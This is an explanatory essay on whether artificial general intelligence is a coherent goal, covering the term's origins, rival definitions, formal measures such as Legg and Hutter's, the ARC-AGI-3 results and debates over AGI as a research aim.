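# Whether artificial general intelligence is a coherent goal or an illusion

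## What people mean when they call AGI an illusion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. People disagree about the exact definition, and about whether anyone could build such a system, whether anyone should try, and whether one already exists. Those who call AGI an illusion may mean any of several things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

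### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland on how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud had in mind machines that could reason with general knowledge and take the place of a human brain in running a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to copy the brain's design or be "conscious".

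Computer scientists came up with the same term separately. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he emailed friends for ideas and that Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) then applied the term to research "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term".

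The name AGI was partly a protest against how narrow AI research had become. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that some researchers thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, and wanted to return to the old goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as "a pejorative" for everybody else's work. Goertzel himself admits that "general" fits badly, since every real system solves some kinds of problem better than others.

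Since then the range of tasks has narrowed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks, narrowing first to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a definition of that last kind and judges that Anthropic's newest model "almost" meets it.

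The level of performance expected of AGI has crept up. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) reports a complaint from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that many people who speak of AGI now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. But performance is different from generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting programs from which today's chatbots descend, were general and barely articulate. Companies have also defined AGI in economic terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists a definition based on $100 billion in profits.

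A few technical terms recur in these disputes. A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and most current AI systems have one at their core. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available at a given date. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. A *capability* is what a system can do under suitable conditions, which can be very different from what it did on one occasion. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done badly on a puzzle benchmark, scored three times as high after staff changed two settings in the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The new settings let the same model keep its earlier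 reasoning and condense long histories.

### Four claims and their opposite

Some critics hold that the term "AGI" has no definite meaning. *The Relativity of AGI (2026)* argues formally that competence is always relative to a set of tasks, how often each task occurs, a scoring method and a resource budget. If these are left unspecified, the claim "this system is AGI" is, on this account, undefined rather than false.

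Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, comes close to the same position. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, because cognitive abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Strictly, though, this is a claim about the world, and she has to give the term some meaning to deny that anything fits it. Her claim also leaves open whether a machine could do everything people do using many separate abilities.

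Critics often point to the number of rival definitions, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence (2025)* adds that most AGI papers never define "general purpose". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with different definitions may each mean something definite. To show that AGI is an illusion, critics would need a definition that looks settled but still leads careful testers to opposite verdicts on the same system.

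Other critics accept that the concept is clear but deny that any machine could satisfy it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human intelligence is the product of a complex system whose behaviour mathematics can capture only in part, so no program can reproduce it. They call this claim "modal and universal", meaning that it concerns what could ever happen and covers every machine. They accept that no list of present failures can establish it. After several pages on faulty benchmarks, they conclude that the faults weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but don't show that it is impossible.

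It is debatable how strong a sense of "impossible" Landgrebe and Smith's arguments support. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that their earlier book had shown AGI to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not logically impossible. The 2026 essay partly supports his reading. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one will ever obtain the equations and starting state needed to simulate a brain, but they do not deny that a computer could run the simulation if it had them. Their conclusion covers every possible machine, but it depends heavily on a premise about what human beings can find out.

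That brings the position close to a third one, that AGI is possible in principle but people will never build it. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, roughly holds this view. In a press release on ScienceBlog, she grants for the sake of argument that AGI is possible in principle, but answers that "principle isn't enough to make it actually doable". In the same release, she also calls AGI "impossible" and its pursuit a waste of humanity's resources. Each of these claims needs its own support. An argument about limited data and computing power, if it works, supports the claim that AGI isn't doable in practice, but it supports "never" only if it holds for every method, not just those now in use.

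The complaint about waste belongs to a fourth claim, that AGI is a bad aim whether or not it is possible. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* argues for replacing it with several specific scientific, engineering and societal goals. If researchers do want a single unifying goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". Someone could accept all of this and still expect AGI within a few years.

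Others reject the illusion view and claim that AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend this claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent, as reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A similarly titled, unsigned web page, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence? (2026)*, reproduces the passage in which they assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the contrary view as coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI, so they do not answer Gopnik. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that executives at Nvidia and OpenAI also announced AGI in September 2026, without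 giving a definition or a test.

| Claim | A holder | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term has no definite meaning | *The Relativity of AGI* | Careful testers reach opposite verdicts on one system, and no further fact could settle the matter | A definition, fixed in advance, that different testers apply with the same result |
| No machine could be AGI | Landgrebe and Smith | A valid argument whose premises hold for every kind of machine | A false premise or a gap in the argument; one working AGI |
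| People could build AGI but never will | Van Rooij | Needs for data, computing power or money beyond any likely supply, whatever the method | Continued progress on the missing tasks at a cost people will pay; one working AGI |
| AGI is a bad aim | *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* | Useful research neglected, or harm done, because of the goal | Better results from pursuing AGI than from narrower goals |
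| AGI already exists | Chen and colleagues | One system that matches people across a stated range of tasks | Tasks in that range that the system still fails after serious efforts to get its best performance |

### What one benchmark score settles

A new result on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark on which OpenAI changed its settings, affects some of these claims more than others. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation behind the test tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its *human baseline* for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished.

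In September 2026 OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare all companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the same harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving a model's reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

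The result mainly concerns what people can achieve in practice. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that efficient use of actions would still separate people from machines, but on this test it did not. Sceptics who relied on that difference must now name another obstacle. One candidate is cost. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried. The comparison is rough because the larger sum covers a whole set of games. The run that reached 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000.

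The score is less of a problem for Landgrebe and Smith, because their argument concerns open-ended environments and ARC Prize describes the games as deterministic, with closed-ended goals. They also predict that tests on material kept out of training will show machines unable to cope with sequences they have not met before. Astra coped with unfamiliar games, which counts somewhat against this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that such games are not the kind of data they meant, or that OpenAI may have trained the model on similar ones, which the score alone cannot rule out. Even if the prediction failed, that would not refute the argument about mathematics behind it.

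The score doesn't show whether the term "AGI" means anything. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning new games quickly matters a good deal under that definition, but less under OpenAI's charter, since few employers pay for it. The score also doesn't help anyone decide whether AGI is a good goal. It gives some support to the claim that AGI exists, but only for one kind of task, and ARC Prize writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

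### Always a thought experiment?

METR calls AGI a "hypothetical" system, which describes only the present. The view that AGI will *always* remain a thought experiment is much stronger. Briefly's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Be a Myth?*, taken from an opinion column, raises a version of this view as a question, suggesting that AGI may be "not delayed, but conceptually misframed".

The strongest support for "always" would be a sound argument that no machine could be AGI. The forecast that people will never build one is weaker support, because it has to hold for methods nobody has invented and budgets nobody has proposed. Evidence about the limits of today's LLMs provides only partial support.

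The claim that AGI has no definite meaning, which the column leans towards, is an awkward basis for calling AGI an illusion. If "this system is AGI" is undefined, then so is "no system will ever be AGI". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) similarly points out that commentators who rule AGI out are assuming that some definition is possible. A critic may still say that nobody will ever be able to announce AGI in a way that doesn't depend on the chosen tasks. That may be right, but it would not stop machines from doing, one after another, all the tasks people do.

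The objection that AGI is a bad goal does not support the claim that it will remain hypothetical. People have built many things that others thought they should not build, and the objection would prevent AGI only if enough people acted on it.

### Doing a task and understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers are so good that readers outside think a native speaker wrote them, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Running a program is also a matter of following rules, so Searle concluded that it cannot by itself give a machine understanding.

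In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, the answers that leave the room are stipulated to be as good as a native speaker's. They are equally good whether Searle is right that nothing in the room understands Chinese or, as some critics reply, the room as a whole does. Whether a system is conscious likewise doesn't change how good its answers are, so Gubrud could leave consciousness out of his 1997 definition of AGI. Goertzel avoided the older label "strong AI" for a related reason: philosophers already used it for a claim about minds.

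Inferring "it will fail at this task" from "it does not really understand" requires evidence about the task. In everyday use, though, understanding can mean a capability that new cases can test. A pupil who understands fractions can do fractions that were not in the lesson. If someone defines AGI as requiring consciousness, Searle's argument becomes a reason to think that no program could ever qualify, but not a reason to expect that people will keep any particular job that a machine might do.

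## Whether "general intelligence" has a definite meaning

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that general intelligence does not exist because mental abilities trade off against one another. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, also denied that it exists, but for a different reason. On a podcast in December 2025, he said that people use "general" to mean human-level, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and the public reply from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

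### LeCun's count of possible functions

LeCun's everyday example is chess. Playing well requires searching a branching tree of moves, and machines easily beat people because people lack the speed and memory for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, asks whether humans are truly general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the paper argues that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

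In a reply to Hassabis on X, LeCun also used a count to argue that brains can compute almost none of the possible visual tasks. If the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either on or off, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different patterns. In this simplified picture, a visual task is a rule that answers yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. If a brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, a complete description of the brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits. All possible brains of that size can therefore compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different rules. That exponent is far smaller than the exponent for the total number of rules, which is roughly 10^301,030.

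The count is correct, but any finite machine would also compute only a vanishingly small share of the rules, even a data centre with a hundred thousand times the brain's storage. Almost all the rules that brains miss are enormous random tables. Writing one down would take about 10^301,030 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody could set such a task, so failing at it isn't much of a limitation.

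LeCun's claim is persuasive for problems that have structure but don't suit a brain, such as chess or calculations with thousands of interacting quantities, which people are bad at. This is a reason to avoid the word "general", but, like Gopnik's trade-offs, it doesn't rule out a machine that does everything people do. Columbia Engineering reports that LeCun said in a talk that he hated the term AGI and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", but believed machines could reach human-level intelligence.

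### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He holds that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any computer can. In response to the chess example, he wrote that it is amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

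The appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it looks. A 1980s home computer is also a Turing machine, apart from its limited memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis does ask for more, since he speaks of a system that can *learn* anything computable, not merely run a program that someone else supplies. But "given enough time and memory" ignores resource limits, which were the subject of LeCun's complaint. A person with unlimited pens and paper could follow a chess program by hand, but would run out of time in a timed game.

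The invention of chess is better evidence because it is an example of what people have done with limited brains in limited time, across fields that did not exist when those brains evolved. That is breadth in the ordinary sense, and LeCun's count is not evidence against it. The two men mostly disagree about whether "general" should refer to every possible function or to the problems that arise in the world.

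### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hassabis's concession about specialising refers to the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, a version for search and optimisation in 1997. In the learning version, no learner does better than any other on cases it has not seen when results are averaged over all possible problems.

For example, a learner might have to answer yes or no about each of four objects after seeing the right answers for three. There are sixteen ways to assign answers to four objects, and only two agree with the three known answers, one with "yes" for the last object and one with "no". If both are weighted equally, any guess is right half the time, whether it comes from careful reasoning or a coin toss. The same is true with more objects, because for every problem on which a method beats chance, there is another, with the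 unseen answers reversed, on which it does worse than chance by the same amount.

The theorem assumes that all those problems count equally, but in the real world they don't. For example, a rule that predicts tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's and a rule that predicts the opposite are equally accurate on average across all conceivable sequences of wet and dry days. In most real places, the first rule is more accurate because weather tends to persist.

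Real problems are a very unusual selection from all possible problems. With twenty yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a complete table of yes-or-no answers takes 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs are a million bits or shorter, so fewer than one table in 2^48,575 can be compressed to that length, a saving of only about 5%. Nearly every possible problem therefore has no pattern to find. The problems people care about usually have far shorter descriptions, which is why learning from examples works on them.

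The theorem does establish that a successful learner must have some built-in assumptions that suit its problems. *The Relativity of AGI* infers that no notion of general learning is independent of the mix of tasks, which is right if "general" has to cover every possible mix. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions claiming true generality conflict with the theorem, while definitions limited to human abilities are not general. The second objection is again about the word "general". A machine that can do whatever people can do need not beat every rival on random tables. How broad a useful set of assumptions can be is an empirical question, and it can apparently be quite broad, since similar neural networks learn from text, images and protein sequences.

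### Legg and Hutter's measure

One way to define generality is to keep every problem but stop counting them equally. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

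Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with a new observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
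- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, a single number between 0 and 1.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Doing well in simple environments therefore matters most, though every environment has some weight. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not make all agents equal here. Researchers can only approximate Υ, since no program can compute K for every environment, but a measure can be well defined without being computable.

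The more serious objection is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the definition doesn't single out one language. In other uses of K this matters little, because switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for long descriptions. In the Legg–Hutter sum, however, short descriptions carry most of the weight, so a few bits can change which agent scores higher.

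For example, someone could build a reference machine whose only one-bit program simulates an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is "0", and nothing otherwise. That environment gets a weight of one half, so an agent that only prints "0" scores at least 0.5. A highly capable agent that begins with "1" can score at most 0.5, because all other environments together carry no more than the other half of the weight. A different machine could reward "1" instead. Jan Leike and Hutter himself generalised the problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. Researchers could reasonably reject such machines as perverse and pick a natural one, but this requires a judgement about which environments matter, and the formula was supposed to replace that judgement.

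### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

*The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, defines AGI relative to four choices, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) for a system A: the set of tasks T, the task *distribution* μ (how often each task occurs), the scoring rule Π, and a budget B of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. Given those choices, a system counts as AGI if it satisfies nine conditions. One is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with at least a set probability. Others require it to adapt to new tasks, benefit from earlier ones, use tools, judge its own chances of success and obey constraints.

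The nine conditions and the four things that AGI is relative to are stipulations. They are sensible, but no theorem requires others to adopt them. The claim that "A is AGI" has no definite meaning without a distribution follows from these stipulations, as Majumdar acknowledges by stating that the formal result holds "under the semantics of this paper".

Given the definition, he proves that the verdict can depend on the distribution. He takes one task that a system does well and one that it does badly, and considers two worlds, each containing only one of the tasks. If the pass mark lies between the two scores, the system passes in one world and fails in the other. This shows only that the verdict can flip for some systems. The proof also covers only pass marks, not the conditions that tools and earlier experience must make the system better.

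According to the abstract, a second result is that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy AGI status. But the theorem itself requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%, a change must move at least four percentage points of the weight to make the system fail the breadth condition. Tiny changes matter only for a system already close to the limit, as with any pass mark.

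Majumdar also claims that no finite test could settle the matter for every possible distribution. His argument assumes that samples can't distinguish a distribution on which the system passes from one that adds failing tasks beyond the tolerated rate, but they often can. If failing tasks make up 10% of the second distribution, a tester who draws 100 tasks has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of drawing none of them. The claim does hold for borderline cases, because no finite sample can reliably distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one just above it.

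The most useful theorem in the paper is that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's average score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task. A system that clears the bar on its worst task therefore clears it under every distribution, so "above the bar on every task" is a standard for AGI that does not depend on the distribution. Majumdar takes the theorem to show that no such standard can exist. He admits that worst-case standards are well defined, but sets them aside because they are unattainable for rich sets of tasks and because adding one hostile task can ruin a score. Those practical drawbacks do not make the standard undefined.

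### When the weights matter

Three imaginary systems each get a score between 0 and 1 on each of three types of task, say answering factual questions, learning a new game and running a month-long project.

| System | Questions | New games | Long projects | Average, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Average, weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
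| C | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A beats B by 0.76 to 0.44 if most of the work is answering questions, but B beats A by 0.56 to 0.34 if most of it is games and projects. The order changes when questions carry 4/9 of the weight. The question of which is more capable "in general" has no answer until someone chooses the weights.

C, by contrast, is ahead of both A and B however the tasks are weighted, so even two people who disagree completely about which tasks matter will agree that it is ahead. Its lead over A is 0.05 times the first weight plus 0.5 times each of the others. Since weights are never negative and add up to 1, that lead is at least 0.05. By the same reasoning, its lead over B is at least 0.1.

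The usual definition of AGI, which requires the whole human range of tasks, has this second form. It compares the machine with a person instead of with B, and the machine must do at least as well on every task in a long list, so no weights are needed. This standard is hard to meet, and whether a machine meets it depends on how finely the list is divided. For example, C's 0.7 on new games might be the average of 1.0 on puzzles and 0.4 on negotiation games. If B scores 0.6 on both, B beats C at negotiation, so C no longer leads on every task. Anyone who claims that a machine meets the standard therefore has to specify the list.

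The resource budget can change the result too, as with GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 score depended on the harness.

### Three working definitions

Researchers and companies have made these choices differently. Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to replace AGI with a goal centred on adaptability, sort definitions partly by the range of tasks they cover and partly by whether they stress *learning* new tasks or *doing* known ones.

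In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a psychological theory of human abilities, to divide cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and visual processing. Each area contributes a tenth of the total score, and 100% means AGI. The equal weights are a convention that affects scores below 100%, and it is hard to tell what a system at 60% lacks without looking at its score in each area. The weights don't matter at 100%, because that score requires full marks in every area.

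François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from the old. If one system masters a game in ten rounds and another reaches the same level after ten million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, other things being equal. He also held that such a measure only makes sense over a stated scope of tasks, and chose the range of tasks humans can handle for comparing machines with people.

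Under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, market prices determine how much each task counts, so unpaid work such as raising one's own children counts for little or nothing. These weights also change, because if a machine does a job cheaply, the price of that job falls, which reduces the machine's share of valuable work.

| Definition | Tasks | Weights | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Every environment a computer can simulate | More for simpler environments | Expected reward |
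| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of human cognition | One tenth each | Matching a well-educated adult |
| Chollet | A stated scope, here human-like tasks | Set by whoever builds the test | Skill gained for a given amount of prior knowledge and practice |
| OpenAI | Paid work | Economic value | Outperforming people at "most" of it |

The same system could meet one of these definitions and fall short of another. A model might outperform people at most office jobs after training on vast records of office work, but learn unfamiliar games slowly and forget each conversation when it ends. If office jobs make up most economically valuable work, it could meet OpenAI's definition. It would do badly on Chollet's and fall short of Hendrycks's on long-term memory. These three judgments are consistent because each definition tests for something different.

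### Vague or incoherent

A definition of AGI is incoherent if nothing could satisfy it, because its requirements conflict with one another or with mathematics. One example is "a learner that beats all others, averaged over every possible problem", which the no-free-lunch theorem rules out. Another is "a program that solves every problem". As Majumdar notes, there are problems that no program can solve, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop.

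A vague term can apply to things even though its boundary is unclear. People can disagree about whether a seventeen-year-old is an adult while agreeing that a toddler is not and a grandmother is. AGI, in the sense of doing what people can do, looks vague in the same way. A thermostat meets none of the definitions in the table, but most people who use the term would apply it to a machine that matched skilled people on every kind of intellectual task anyone had listed, including learning new ones as quickly as they do.

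Some apparent vagueness is just missing detail. For example, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" but doesn't say how to measure "most." Suppose a system outperforms people in 60% of occupations, but those occupations account for only 45% of all wages. A tester who counts occupations would call it AGI and one who counts wages would not, even if they were equally careful and agreed on all the facts about the system. OpenAI could settle their disagreement by saying which measure it meant.

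The same remedy works against Majumdar's conclusion that predicting a date for AGI is a category error. He objects to predictions that leave out the tasks and the scoring method, so his objection doesn't apply to a forecast that specifies both. Today's systems are mostly like A, very strong on some tasks and weak on others, so the answer for them can depend on the choice of weights. That choice matters less the closer a system comes to C's position relative to people.

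## Whether AGI is a useful goal for research

A goal can be coherent and reachable but still be bad to pursue. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, makes this case without defining AGI or arguing that it is impossible. The authors object to making AGI a "north star", a single aim that steers a whole field. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

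### The six traps

People fall into the *illusion of consensus* when they use the same word and wrongly assume they have the same aim. In January 2025, at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank told President Trump to expect AGI within his term, according to Tech Policy Press's *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Listeners could not tell whether Son meant a machine that does most paid work, one that learns as fast as a person, or something else, so they could not tell what would prove him wrong.

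Vague terms can also make bad science worse. One research team presented a model's ability to link objects to their visual setting as evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that researchers who make such claims use an everyday word without considering whether the model's ability matches the human one.

*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about what matters as if it were purely technical. One of the paper's examples is universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure, which does depend on someone's choice of reference machine.

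A *goal lottery* occurs when researchers adopt a goal because of money or luck, though it has little else to recommend it. For example, researchers gain reputation and funding by topping popular benchmarks, even where leaked test questions make the scores a poor guide to how a system performs in use. *Generality debt* builds up when developers count on a tool's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but those are hard to define for a system advertised as working in any environment.

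*Normalised exclusion* means that the people a technology affects, and experts from other fields, have no say in its goals. For example, under a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI achieves AGI only when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The two companies chose that figure, and it differs from OpenAI's public definition of AGI. A company could earn that much from a few popular products while people still did most paid work better than its systems.

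Some of these cases have little to do with AGI. Benchmark chasing is common in research on narrow systems too. One of the paper's examples of exclusion, image software that mistook Black people for gorillas, was reported in 2015 in products that nobody sold as general intelligence. The authors claim only that talk of AGI aggravates existing problems, but even that needs a comparison, and they offer none. Someone could check, for instance, whether papers that present their results as progress towards AGI contain more unsupported claims than similar papers that don't. The Son and Microsoft cases are stronger, because in both, people based a promise or a contract on a term that had no shared meaning.

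Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to replace AGI with several specific goals and let a wider group of people help choose them, including users, outside experts and the workers who label training data. Funders would also spread computing power across several approaches. The researchers concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps they describe, but they argue that "intelligence" and "generality" are such appealing words that even careful researchers risk feeding hype by using them.

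Their fallback goal, supporting and benefiting human beings, is no more precise than AGI. A benchmark can't settle, for example, whether an AI companion benefits a lonely person. They want democratic deliberation to settle such questions, which may well be the right method, but then vagueness alone can't be their reason for rejecting AGI.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, want to keep a single goal but change it. They hold that human intelligence is specialised, so they see no reason to make its range the goal. They propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. Researchers would measure how fast a system acquires new skills rather than check which skills it already has.

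They argue partly that focusing effort on one kind of task usually produces better results on it than spreading the same effort over many. Their example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, and they don't think the same AI should also fold laundry. But they also allow for systems that pass each task to a suitable specialist part. A system that did this across the whole range of tasks humans can do would be AGI in the usual sense, so their argument is more about how to build such a system than about whether to aim for one.

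The paper argues that a useful goal must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. SAI passes the consistency test because it doesn't claim to be general. On feasibility, the paper argues that no system with finite resources could already do everything, so it requires only that the system be able to learn. This improves on a fixed list of skills, though the paper acknowledges that Chollet's definition is very similar.

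SAI does less well on the third test. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize OpenAI's definition because testers would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks, but testers of SAI would have to choose which new skills to time from an equally open range. One system may learn board games faster and another languages, so the choice of skills can determine which system scores higher, as the choice of weights can for AGI. Measuring only speed also ignores what a system knew beforehand, which Chollet's measure takes into account.

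The authors admit that they have not defined "utility" or said how to determine a task's importance. They suggest economic value and societal agreement as candidates and leave the choice to others. Using economic value would make the definition depend on shifting prices, as OpenAI's charter does. Their wording is also inconsistent. In the abstract, they call for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything *important* people can do, but their formal definition covers *any* task people can do. The abstract's version leaves out many tasks, and nobody can say which ones without a way to determine importance.

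SAI therefore gives researchers a clearer quantity to measure than "human-level" does, but its scope is about as vague as AGI's. A tester can remove the vagueness from either term by fixing the tasks and the unit of speed, as ARC-AGI-3 does when it counts the actions a player needs to master an unfamiliar game.

### Hype and a missing stage

A vague goal may suit the people who raise money for it. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves defines deep hype as overpromising about a future so distant and undefined that hardly anyone can check the claims now. He argues that backers of a narrowly defined technology find it hard to recover from failure, while backers of AGI can revise what it will do and when it will arrive.

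His evidence is statements and documents from AGI's promoters. These contain grand promises and shifting dates, but they don't show how much investment the vagueness attracted, because investors may also have been paying for products that already worked. He also assumes from the start that AGI is technically infeasible, so his study isn't evidence for that claim.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes a target between narrow and general AI. It is a system that performs competitively on varied tasks without any *hyperparameters*, the settings, such as the size of each learning step, that people normally choose by hand. Kriuk describes four stages:

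- Narrow systems have many such settings.
- Automated systems tune them, but need settings of their own.
- Adaptive systems have none.
- General systems also form their own goals.

Kriuk concedes that no system is yet adaptive in this sense. A developer can reduce the number of settings by fixing the value of one in the code, without making the system more adaptive. Only the requirement of competitive performance on varied tasks guards against this, and Kriuk doesn't specify how competitive the performance or how varied the tasks must be.

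### What a vague goal can still do

Doctors have worked to improve health for centuries without an agreed definition of it. The World Health Organization's constitution defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which few people reach. Health workers could still eradicate smallpox, because any sensible definition counts smallpox as bad for health. Similarly, a system that forgets every conversation falls short on many accounts of AGI, so researchers can work on memory without settling the rest of the definition.

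The comparison with health also supports the critics. Medical researchers measure specific outcomes, such as blood pressure or five-year survival, rather than "health" itself, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for goals of this kind. No contract depends on when humanity becomes healthy, and a vague term does less harm as a general aim than as an endpoint.

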